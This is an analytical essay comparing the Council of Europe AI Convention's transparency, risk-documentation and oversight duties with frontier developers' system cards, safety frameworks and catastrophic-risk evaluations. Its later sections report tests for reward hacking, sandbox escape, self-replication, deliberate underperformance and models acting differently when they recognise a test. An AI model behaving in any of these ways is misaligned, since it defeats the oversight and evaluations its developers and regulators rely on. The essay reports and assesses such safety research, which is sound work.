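# Transparency, Oversight and Remedy in the Council of Europe AI Convention, Compared with Frontier AI Safety Disclosure

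## The treaty, its reach over companies, and the documents developers publish

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty on how governments should keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, as number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union and older. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the Convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. States that join it undertake to secure transparency about AI systems, oversight of them, notice to people dealing with one, and remedies when a system leads to a violation of human rights.

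Over roughly the same years, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish long reports on new models and standing policies on dangerous ones. Much of their testing is for mass harm, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Convention does not mention mass harm, but its duties are general and could still cover it. Whether they would oblige anyone to disclose such tests, and to whom, depends first on whom the treaty binds.

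### What states take on

The Framework Convention binds states and the EU. Nearly every duty in it opens with "Each Party shall" (Council of Europe, 2024). A state or the EU becomes a Party once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force, whereas a signatory has only signed. Companies cannot be Parties or signatories. The Council of Europe signed a "framework cooperation agreement" with Microsoft (Council of Europe, 2026), but despite the similar name, that agreement is separate and gives Microsoft no obligations under the Convention.

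Seven articles matter for a comparison with what developers publish:

- Article 8: Parties must have adequate transparency and oversight requirements in place, fitted to the context and the risk.
- Article 9: Parties must see to it that someone is accountable and responsible when AI activities harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Article 14: Parties must make effective remedies available for human rights violations, backed by documentation and a way to complain.
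- Article 15: Parties must guarantee procedural safeguards to people whose rights a system significantly affects, and seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI.
- Article 16: Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- Article 25: Parties must, as appropriate, exchange relevant information with each other, including on risks from research and the private sector.
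- Article 26: Parties must set up or designate independent mechanisms to oversee compliance.

These duties differ in strength. A government that has designated no oversight mechanism has plainly breached Article 26, but the phrases "seek to ensure" in Article 15 and "as appropriate" in Article 25 leave much room to dispute what those articles require. None of the seven requires a company to write a particular document or sets a deadline for one.

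The treaty is deliberately loose. Its preamble refers to its "framework character" and leaves specific issues to possible further instruments. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to a December 2020 feasibility study by the committee that first examined the idea of an AI treaty. A framework convention, a form the Council of Europe has rarely used, sets broad principles and lets states decide how to carry them out, whereas an ordinary convention would have set more concrete obligations and given rights to persons. The committee thought that detailed rules for AI might be premature and that rigid ones might obstruct innovation. It also expected states to be more willing to bind themselves to general principles.

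Most of the flexibility comes from the recurring phrase "adopt or maintain measures". The Explanatory Report, the commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), says that a Party may pass new measures or keep applying existing ones, and that either may be equally sufficient (para. 17). The "margin of flexibility" (para. 16) is wide, because measures include not only legislation but also compliance standards, guidance, circulars, court decisions, and industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation (para. 20). A general data protection or anti-discrimination law can serve as well as one written for AI (para. 21). The drafters wanted Parties to apply their existing human rights obligations to a new technology, and stated that they did not intend any provision to create new human rights or new human rights obligations (para. 13).

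So a state with solid existing law could conceivably ratify and change very little. Under paragraphs 18 and 19, though, each Party should first assess the risks in a given context and then decide whether its existing rules are enough. Article 1(2) also requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Severity counts as well as probability, which matters for harms that are improbable but enormous. The Convention has no list of risk classes like the one in the EU's AI Act, so each government does the grading itself.

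The drafters' own examples in paragraph 18 are more everyday: welfare benefits, credit decisions, hiring, criminal justice, border control, policing and targeted advertising. The paragraph does not mention a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The negotiators did know about the debate about frontier AI safety, because paragraph 8 lists the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, among the texts that inspired them.

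Such general duties may still have force. Stoyanova argues that the Convention's higher level of abstraction does not make its obligations weaker, and the Explanatory Report offers her some support. In paragraph 38, the drafters describe the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights obligations as one "of result and not an obligation of means". Governments may therefore choose their method, but they must achieve the result.

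Enforcement is more limited. Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the governments that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty sets up no court, and Article 29 leaves disputes between Parties to negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty may also have some indirect influence through the European Court of Human Rights, where people can bring cases. Stoyanova notes that this court routinely draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights.

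### How far to trust the Explanatory Report

Much of the above rests on the Explanatory Report, which has a lower standing than the treaty. It opens with a disclaimer that it does not provide "an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help readers understand the treaty. Stoyanova places the report within the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A lawyer can use it as a supplementary means of interpretation or as part of the context for the treaty's words.

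The Council of Europe publishes explanatory reports because it keeps the records of its treaty negotiations secret. In 1965 the Committee of Ministers, its decision-making body, rejected a proposal to publish the working papers of negotiations and agreed instead to publish a commentary that would not reveal what any delegation had argued. The AI negotiations followed the same practice. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat about the preparatory papers in 2025, it replied that they were "not publicly accessible". Besides the Explanatory Report, four published drafts and the feasibility study, there is little to show what the negotiators meant by a phrase. Lawyers will therefore probably rely on the report more than its disclaimer warrants, but an argument that depends on a single paragraph of it is still weaker than one that depends on an article of the Convention.

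### Signatures, one ratification, and no entry into force

The Convention is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In the Dutch Treaty Database, a public government register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification as of 23 October 2026. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe (2026), whose Secretary General receives the ratifications, announced the same date and also counts 21 signatories.

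The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified on the day of that database entry, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Until it is in force, any statement about what Parties "must" do describes duties that are not yet binding.

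Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The last is the EU. No EU country has signed separately, and higher totals usually come from counting the EU's 27 members individually.

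Some pages report that the treaty is in force or about to be. Werner (2024) wrote in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that the treaty had passed the threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025, with the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The official record contradicts each of these claims. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified the treaty, and France is not on the list.

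Further ratifications may take a while. Switzerland, one of the governments working most openly on the subject, plans to hold a consultation on a draft implementing law in spring 2027, according to the federal communications office (OFCOM) page *Artificial intelligence*. Parliament can take up a bill only after the consultation.

### The choice in Article 3(1)(b)

Article 3 treats AI activities differently depending on who carries them out. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the whole Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. According to paragraph 28 of the Explanatory Report, this includes companies acting under a contract with a public authority. If a ministry pays a firm to screen benefit claims with an AI system, the state answers for that screening as if officials had done it. Stoyanova sees the same logic in the general international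 law on state responsibility, but warns that the scope of "acting on behalf of" the state is open to dispute. A developer whose general-purpose model underlies the contractor's product would be hard to classify.

All other private activity falls under Article 3(1)(b), and that includes most of what frontier developers do. Here a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and it must file a declaration on how it intends to do so. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, to private actors. Or it can take "other appropriate measures". (Article 3 also exempts, on certain conditions, research on systems not yet available for use, and it leaves out national security and defence.)

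By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database held three such declarations. Norway declared in one sentence, when it signed, that it will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures, but did not specify any. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act. The remaining 18 signatories have not made a declaration and can wait until they ratify to do so.

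Suppose a company in Oslo and a company in Kyiv offer the same AI system for sorting job applications, and both Norway and Ukraine have ratified the Convention. Norway would have to make sure that transparency requirements cover the Oslo company, that rejected applicants can complain, and that somebody documents the relevant information. Ukraine would have to address the risks that the Kyiv company's system creates, but it could decide which of those elements to include. The Convention would not place a duty on either company. The Oslo company would have these duties only to the extent that Norwegian law imposed them.

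The choice between applying the chapters and promising "other measures" may matter less in practice than it seems. The obligation to address risks is binding, and under paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report it requires a Party to adopt or maintain actual measures, not just acknowledge the risks. But the Party need not pass new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". Paragraph 20 gives similar latitude to Parties that apply the chapters, and includes industry self-regulation among their options. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. Still, only a Party that applies the chapters has accepted a checklist against which others can judge it, article by article.

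Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected governments that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves (paragraph 30), but nothing in Article 3 prevents a government that first applies the treaty's obligations to companies from switching to other measures later.

Switzerland shows what voluntary measures might look like. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants at a meeting on 10 February 2026 discussed how to implement the Convention, focusing on voluntary commitment declarations by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards. The government is also preparing binding rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. It plans to take stock of where Swiss authorities use AI and where the risks lie, according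 to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The Swiss approach suggests that a government can use industry promises to help implement the Convention without relying on them alone.

Under paragraph 29, a Party might point to frontier developers' existing voluntary commitments about dangerous models as its way of addressing the risk. But the obligation rests on the Party, and a policy that a company writes for itself and can change at will is not obviously a measure taken by a state. The government would at least have to act on the policy, for example by negotiating it, endorsing it or checking whether the company follows it.

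### How direct rules for companies left the draft

Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the early ones regulated private actors directly. The Zero Draft of June 2022 and its revision, published in February 2023, defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject", the last being the person affected by the system. Their scope clause covered the design, development and application of AI systems by public or private actors. The drafts also gave AI subjects rights, including access to the relevant records, review by a human, and knowledge that they were interacting with an AI system.

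The Consolidated Working Draft, which the committee published in July 2023, dropped most of this, including the three roles and the direct regulation of private actors. It kept any person's right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, but the final Article 15 turned that right into a duty on each Party to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice. The committee finished its text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

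It is hard to establish why the change happened because governments' positions remain confidential. Civil society groups blamed the United States and other non-member states for weakening the safeguards and for shutting the groups out of the drafting sessions, though the drafters say 68 civil society and industry representatives took part in the wider negotiations as observers. Pressure from non-member states is a plausible explanation, since the feasibility committee had recommended a text that states outside Europe could join, and an optional regime for companies makes joining easier. But Stoyanova cautions that the precise influence of any one state is hard to document.

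That leaves indirect regulation. In her reading, the Convention imposes positive obligations on states with regard to private actors. A positive obligation is a duty under human rights law to act to protect people, including from harm by private parties, and it can require preventive measures. This is the most promising way that a treaty that does not mention catastrophic risk might reach a company that tests for it. Because it always depends on a government to act, it matters a great deal which government is involved.

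For most frontier developers, that government is the American one. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs nearby. The United States signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature. At the time, the State Department presented the treaty as a baseline for governments' own use of AI and gave less attention to companies. In October 2026, after the change of administration in January 2025, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the US signature, with no ratification and no declaration on private actors. If the Convention entered into force now, the US government would have no obligations under Articles 8 to 26. If it did ratify, Article 33 would allow it, as a federal state, to reserve the right to take on only obligations consistent with its division of powers. The federal government would then have to inform states such as California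 of the provisions within their jurisdiction and encourage them to act, but it would not have to compel them.

The position of developers elsewhere varies by country. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, and the United Kingdom has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Mistral, based in Paris, falls under EU law, as do American developers when they put their systems on the EU market. China, whose leading developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, took no part in the negotiations and therefore cannot sign. Under Article 31 it could join only by invitation, once the treaty is in force and every existing Party has agreed.

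### System cards, safety frameworks and evaluations

A system card is a developer's report on a model it has released. It covers the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards against them. Some developers call this a model card, an older term from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. That paper proposed that a trained model should come with a short sheet on its intended uses and on how well it performs for different groups of people, such as by sex or skin type, because a model with good average accuracy can fail badly for some groups. A model card in this original sense would fit naturally under the Convention's article on equality and non-discrimination.

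The documents have since shifted towards other concerns. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, still covered bias and false statements, but it also described how an outside group had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The group found it ineffective at this. Later cards can exceed a hundred pages, and much of their content covers dangers of that kind.

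A safety framework is a standing policy that, unlike a system card, is not limited to one model and also applies to models the company has not built yet. The developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for, sets a threshold for each, and commits to certain steps if a model reaches one, such as protecting the model's files more tightly against theft or delaying the release until better safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first prominent example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the nonprofit evaluator now called METR. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. A promise made to governments but without legal force is fairly close to the voluntary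 measures of paragraph 29, and closer than a policy that a company has adopted purely on its own.

Both kinds of document depend on catastrophic-risk evaluations, which test whether a model could contribute to mass harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to, and should use the results when deciding about training and release.

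OpenAI published the results of a fairly simple trial in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They then attempted tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The biologists in the GPT-4 group used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI interpreted this as a mild uplift at most.

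GPT-4 is long obsolete and the numbers are now of little use for judging current models, but the design shows that an evaluation of this sort estimates how much a tool adds to what a malicious person could do without it. The people whom that person might harm have had no dealings with the model, and no one has made a decision about them that they could contest. Article 14, by contrast, focuses on "affected persons" and the information they need to challenge a decision or the use of a system.

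## A system card set against the duties of transparency and documentation

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with a system card. The Convention played no part in this. If Norway, which has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, had ratified the treaty and it were in force, a Norwegian official could compare the card with Articles 8 and 16 to see how much of what they call for Anthropic publishes anyway. The card contains a lot about tests before release, little about training data, and almost nothing about what happens to people after release.

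### What Articles 8 and 16 require

Article 8 obliges each Party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" for activities throughout the life of an AI system, including ways to identify AI-generated content. The Council of Europe counts testing, verification and validation among those activities in its commentary (para. 15). The tests that fill most of a system card therefore fall within the scope of Article 8, at least once the system is available for use.

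Two items in Article 16(2), on risk management, are directly relevant to system cards. Under Article 16(2)(f), a Party's measures must include documentation of risks, actual and potential impacts, and the approach to managing risk. Under Article 16(2)(g), they must require testing, where appropriate, before a system first becomes available for use and again after a significant modification.

Neither item mentions publication. A national law modelled on Article 16(2)(f) could let a developer keep the file in its own offices and produce it when a regulator asks. Any duty to publish would have to come mainly from Article 8. The Explanatory Report says in paragraph 57 that the workings of a system should be understandable and accessible to the appropriate AI actors and, where necessary and appropriate, to other stakeholders. A law that informed regulators, business customers and affected persons,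 but not the general public, might well satisfy Article 8.

The drafters give specifics only in the commentary. Paragraphs 57 to 62 mention a system's purpose, known limits, training methods, data provenance, quality assurance and risk mitigation. They also mention explainability, the capacity to give an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Paragraph 109, on risk management, adds access for auditors and public reporting of adverse impacts. These are examples of what transparency and documentation can involve, so a Party would not breach the Convention just by leaving one out. But a Party whose law required none of them would struggle to call its requirements adequate.

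According to the commentary, transparency also has limits, because disclosure can conflict with privacy, trade secrets, national security or the rights of third parties, and each Party has to strike its own balance. For frontier models, a company may regard the composition of its training data as a trade secret, and a biology test published in full could help an attacker. The security argument for withholding information is much stronger for test questions and model answers than for the rule a company used to turn its results into a decision.

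### Inside the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

One system card covers both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 because they are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas.

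The card begins with a short account of training, followed by the catastrophic-risk evaluations in Anthropic's safety framework. It then covers cyberattacks, resistance to harmful requests, and safety when the model acts as an agent, working on its own with software tools. A long section on alignment covers whether the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The card also includes an assessment of the model's welfare.

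In biology, Anthropic uses two levels of ability, which it sets out in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released seven weeks before Mythos 5.2. CB-1 covers abilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers abilities related to making novel ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many of these cards, agrees and quotes much of the evidence for that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

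Part of that evidence came from a timed exercise with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Each had 16 participants, who worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours and submitted reports for graders to score. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter.

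If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work more than seven times as fast, but this is an expert guess about what would have happened without the model. OpenAI's January 2024 trial was cruder in most respects, but it did compare people who had the model with people who did not. The low feasibility scores seem to be the stronger evidence, and they support Anthropic's decision.

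The autonomy tests assess whether the model could greatly speed up AI research or take it over. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not cross its threshold for this. The card includes a summary by an outside evaluator, METR, which has republished it with a note on how the work was done (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and to some information from the company, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

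METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. In the meantime, METR studied Anthropic with much more internal information and published a separate assessment a few days before the card came out. Mowshowitz reports its central estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. An estimate of 1.9 is very close to a doubling, and Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision about the threshold. The card was already out of date on this point when it appeared, since METR itself refers readers to the later assessment for its broader view.

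The Opus 5.5 card shows Anthropic's handling of cyber risk most clearly. The model matched or beat the older Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and Anthropic saw no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic also found no critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). It temporarily set the safeguards more cautiously than usual while it worked on a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. Anthropic drew these conclusions from its own test suite.

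The alignment part of the Fable and Mythos card describes more unusual tests. Anthropic looked for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. It also gave the model impossible tasks, checked whether the model would break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and tested whether the model could control what appears in its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also did some testing. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour as well, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript.

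### What Anthropic withheld

The card gives the least detail on training. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in this section from earlier cards, which were already sparse. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI on the previous generation, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's 2025 cards named broad types of data, such as public web pages, non-public data from third parties and conversations of users who had agreed to their use, but readers could not tell from them whether a particular book or database was included.

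Some of the reasoning on risk is in another document. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than fifty pages to the argument that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is unlikely, and the November card only updates that argument. The published version has redactions. An official who wanted to know why Anthropic rates the risk as low would need both documents and still not have the full case. Article 16(2)(f) would probably allow this, since it does not require a developer to put everything in one public file.

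Anthropic did at least disclose its corrections to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It published the card on 9 June and added a list of changes two days later. The original version had the wrong model's name on figures in three places and misstated the setting at which the model did best on one test. These errors are small, but a dated list lets outsiders see what changed, which silently replacing the file would not.

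### OpenAI's and Google's documents

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and has separate parts on biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for self-improvement, according to the summary of the card in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic uses different levels with different definitions, so readers can't tell from the labels alone whether GPT-6.2 Astra poses a greater cyber risk than Mythos 5.2.

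For biology, OpenAI gave early access to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access on 26 October, shared preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions from OpenAI on 6 November, and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Its testers used several variants of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards.

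SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, but it did find a problem with the safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also runs separate filters around it. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never close to harm. Still, this is the clearest case here of the kind of testing that Article 16(2)(g) describes, because outsiders tested a system before its first use, the developer modified it, and the outsiders tested it again.

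OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how unevenly system cards cover their subjects. "Model Data and Training" starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the part on monitorability (whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning) runs from page 43 to page 70.

Google described Gemini 4 Argon in a short public post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and a long technical document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). The report gives about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, covering how an attack might unfold, tests against Google's own capability levels, independent external testing, and the chance that the model recognised a test or deliberately underperformed. It follows nearly the same order as the OpenAI card, and the three companies have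 converged on what a document of this kind should contain.

### From missing cards to cards on release day

Companies were less reliable about publishing model and system cards in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a brief model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until late August.

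By autumn 2026 the largest developers had changed their practice. Anthropic published its system card with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI published its card on the day it launched GPT-6.2. Smaller releases now get documents too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model between two major versions, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to existing models. Such an update might have gone undocumented in 2025, and it fits the words "significantly modified" in Article 16(2)(g) if it was large enough.

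Anthropic has published system cards in quick succession. Between its June and November cards, it released the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the Opus 5.5 card three weeks later. New laws in the EU, California and New York have probably helped to speed up publication, since they make some of this reporting compulsory. Critics of these three companies now complain less about late cards than about what the cards contain.

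### The comparison, item by item

The table compares the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with the treaty and its commentary. "Binding" means binding on a Party to the treaty, not on Anthropic.

| Item | Source and legal strength | What Anthropic provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate transparency, fitted to context and risk | Article 8: treaty text, binding, but "adequate" is open to dispute | A long public card, with most detail on severe risks |
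| Documentation of risks, impacts and risk management | Article 16(2)(f): treaty text, binding, with no duty to publish | Much on potential misuse and misalignment, little on actual impacts |
| Testing before first use and after significant changes | Article 16(2)(g): treaty text, binding "where appropriate" | Extensive tests before release, and a new card for each version |
| Purpose | Commentary only | A general-purpose model with no single intended use |
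| Known limits | Commentary only | Specific weaknesses, such as poor judgement of novelty in biology |
| Training methods | Commentary only | A short summary that has barely changed between versions |
| Data provenance | Commentary only | Broad types of data at most |
| Quality assurance | Commentary, with loose support in Article 12 on reliability | Test results throughout, and dated corrections to an earlier card |
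| Risk mitigation | Commentary on Article 8, and treaty text in Article 16(1) | Biology and cyber safeguards, and restricted access to Mythos |
| Explainability | Commentary only | Research on the model's internal states, of little use to someone asking about one answer |
| Auditor access | Commentary only | Limited access for METR and testing by the UK AI Security Institute, on terms agreed with Anthropic |
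| Public reporting of adverse impacts | Commentary only | Some behaviour during pilot use, but no record of harm after release |

The row on purpose matters because Anthropic cannot describe every use of a general-purpose model in advance. When a system does one particular job, people can learn what to expect from a statement of its purpose, but a general-purpose model has no such job until a customer gives it one. Customers would therefore have to provide much of the transparency that Article 8 calls for.

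Explainability also means something different in the system card than in the Convention. Anthropic's researchers examine the model's internal states to learn whether it is deceptive or recognizes that it is being tested. The Convention's drafters wanted people to be able to find out why a system produced a particular result, especially in areas like healthcare and criminal justice. The research may eventually help with that, but the card does not address it.

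### What the treaty lacks and what the card lacks

Much of the card has no counterpart in the Convention. The treaty does not mention biological weapons, automated AI research, sandbox escapes or models that recognise when they are being tested. The closest passage is a line in the preamble encouraging "consideration of the wider risks and impacts", with human health and the environment among the examples. A preamble guides interpretation but does not impose a duty. The treaty does not cover model welfare because it protects people.

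The card and the Convention also cover some of the same subjects in different terms. The Opus 5.5 card contains results on bias, child safety, mental health, election integrity and political even-handedness. In multi-turn conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Surveillance can affect privacy, which Article 11 protects, and covert influence can affect the democratic processes covered by Article 5. An official could find these results useful.

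The results in a system card describe what a model does in tests, whereas Article 16(2)(f) also covers actual impacts. Suppose an employer uses Claude to rank job applicants and the ranking disadvantages older women. The employer could not learn from a good average score on a bias test that this had happened, which right was at stake or how many people the ranking affected. A card published on release day cannot report the effects of the release, but a later update could if the developer collected reports from customers and affected people and published a summary. The three companies organise their system cards by danger and type of behaviour, not by human right.

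Research from 2025 suggests this is part of a wider pattern. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. Outsiders can test a released model for these problems, but only the developer knows what data it used or how many complaints it has received.

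### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known attempt to measure this kind of disclosure. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The first edition, in October 2023, covered 10 companies, which scored 37 on average. The second, in May 2024, covered 14, and the average rose to 58.

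Alexander Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell to about 40. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Meta dropped from 60 to 31.

The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers had also revised the indicators, adding new ones on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and had included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, it is hard to attribute a drop as steep as Meta's to new indicators alone.

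Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Anthropic's card is also weakest against the drafters' list on two of these, data and impact. IBM was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and to give outside parties such as auditors access to it. IBM's example makes it harder to argue that such disclosure is impossible. It does not prove that a frontier developer could do the same at no commercial cost, because IBM does not build the most capable models.

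The index measures what companies disclose, so a high score would not mean that a company's safety tests were good. It also predates the system cards of autumn 2026.

### Can outsiders check the results?

A system card can be long, accurate and published on time and still leave readers unable to judge its conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly did not explain why their results on tests for dangerous abilities showed that a model was safe. A model could do well on a biology test, and its developer would still conclude that the model lacked the dangerous ability, without saying what score would have led to a different conclusion.

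Seventeen months later Mowshowitz raised much the same objection to the biology results for Mythos 5.2. The numbers went up, Anthropic decided that they had not gone up enough, and he could not tell how much higher they needed to be. He describes the assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he adds that they lead to good decisions most of the time. In the exercise with the 15 working days, for example, readers cannot tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 6 would have put the model in CB-2. Telling them would not help anyone build a weapon, so the security limit in the commentary is a poor reason to withhold the answer. Anthropic may not have a fixed number, because it weighs many tests together.

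If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, good test results are also weaker evidence about ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines what Anthropic disclosed about this for Mythos 5.2. In the automated audit, a judging model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the audited model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

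Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure that weakens its own results. But cheema argues that the wording leaves the true prevalence unclear and that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. That criticism seems right, and the missing estimate is what readers most need. If the model acted more cautiously in those transcripts, the audit may make it look safer than it is. The 43% matters much less if the model merely tried harder at a puzzle.

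The length of a system card also makes it harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that he tries to skip the many things that must be in a card in case something goes wrong but that look exactly as one would expect. He can do so because he has read many other cards. A civil servant with one card and a copy of the Explanatory Report would have more trouble finding the two or three passages on which the decision to release depended.

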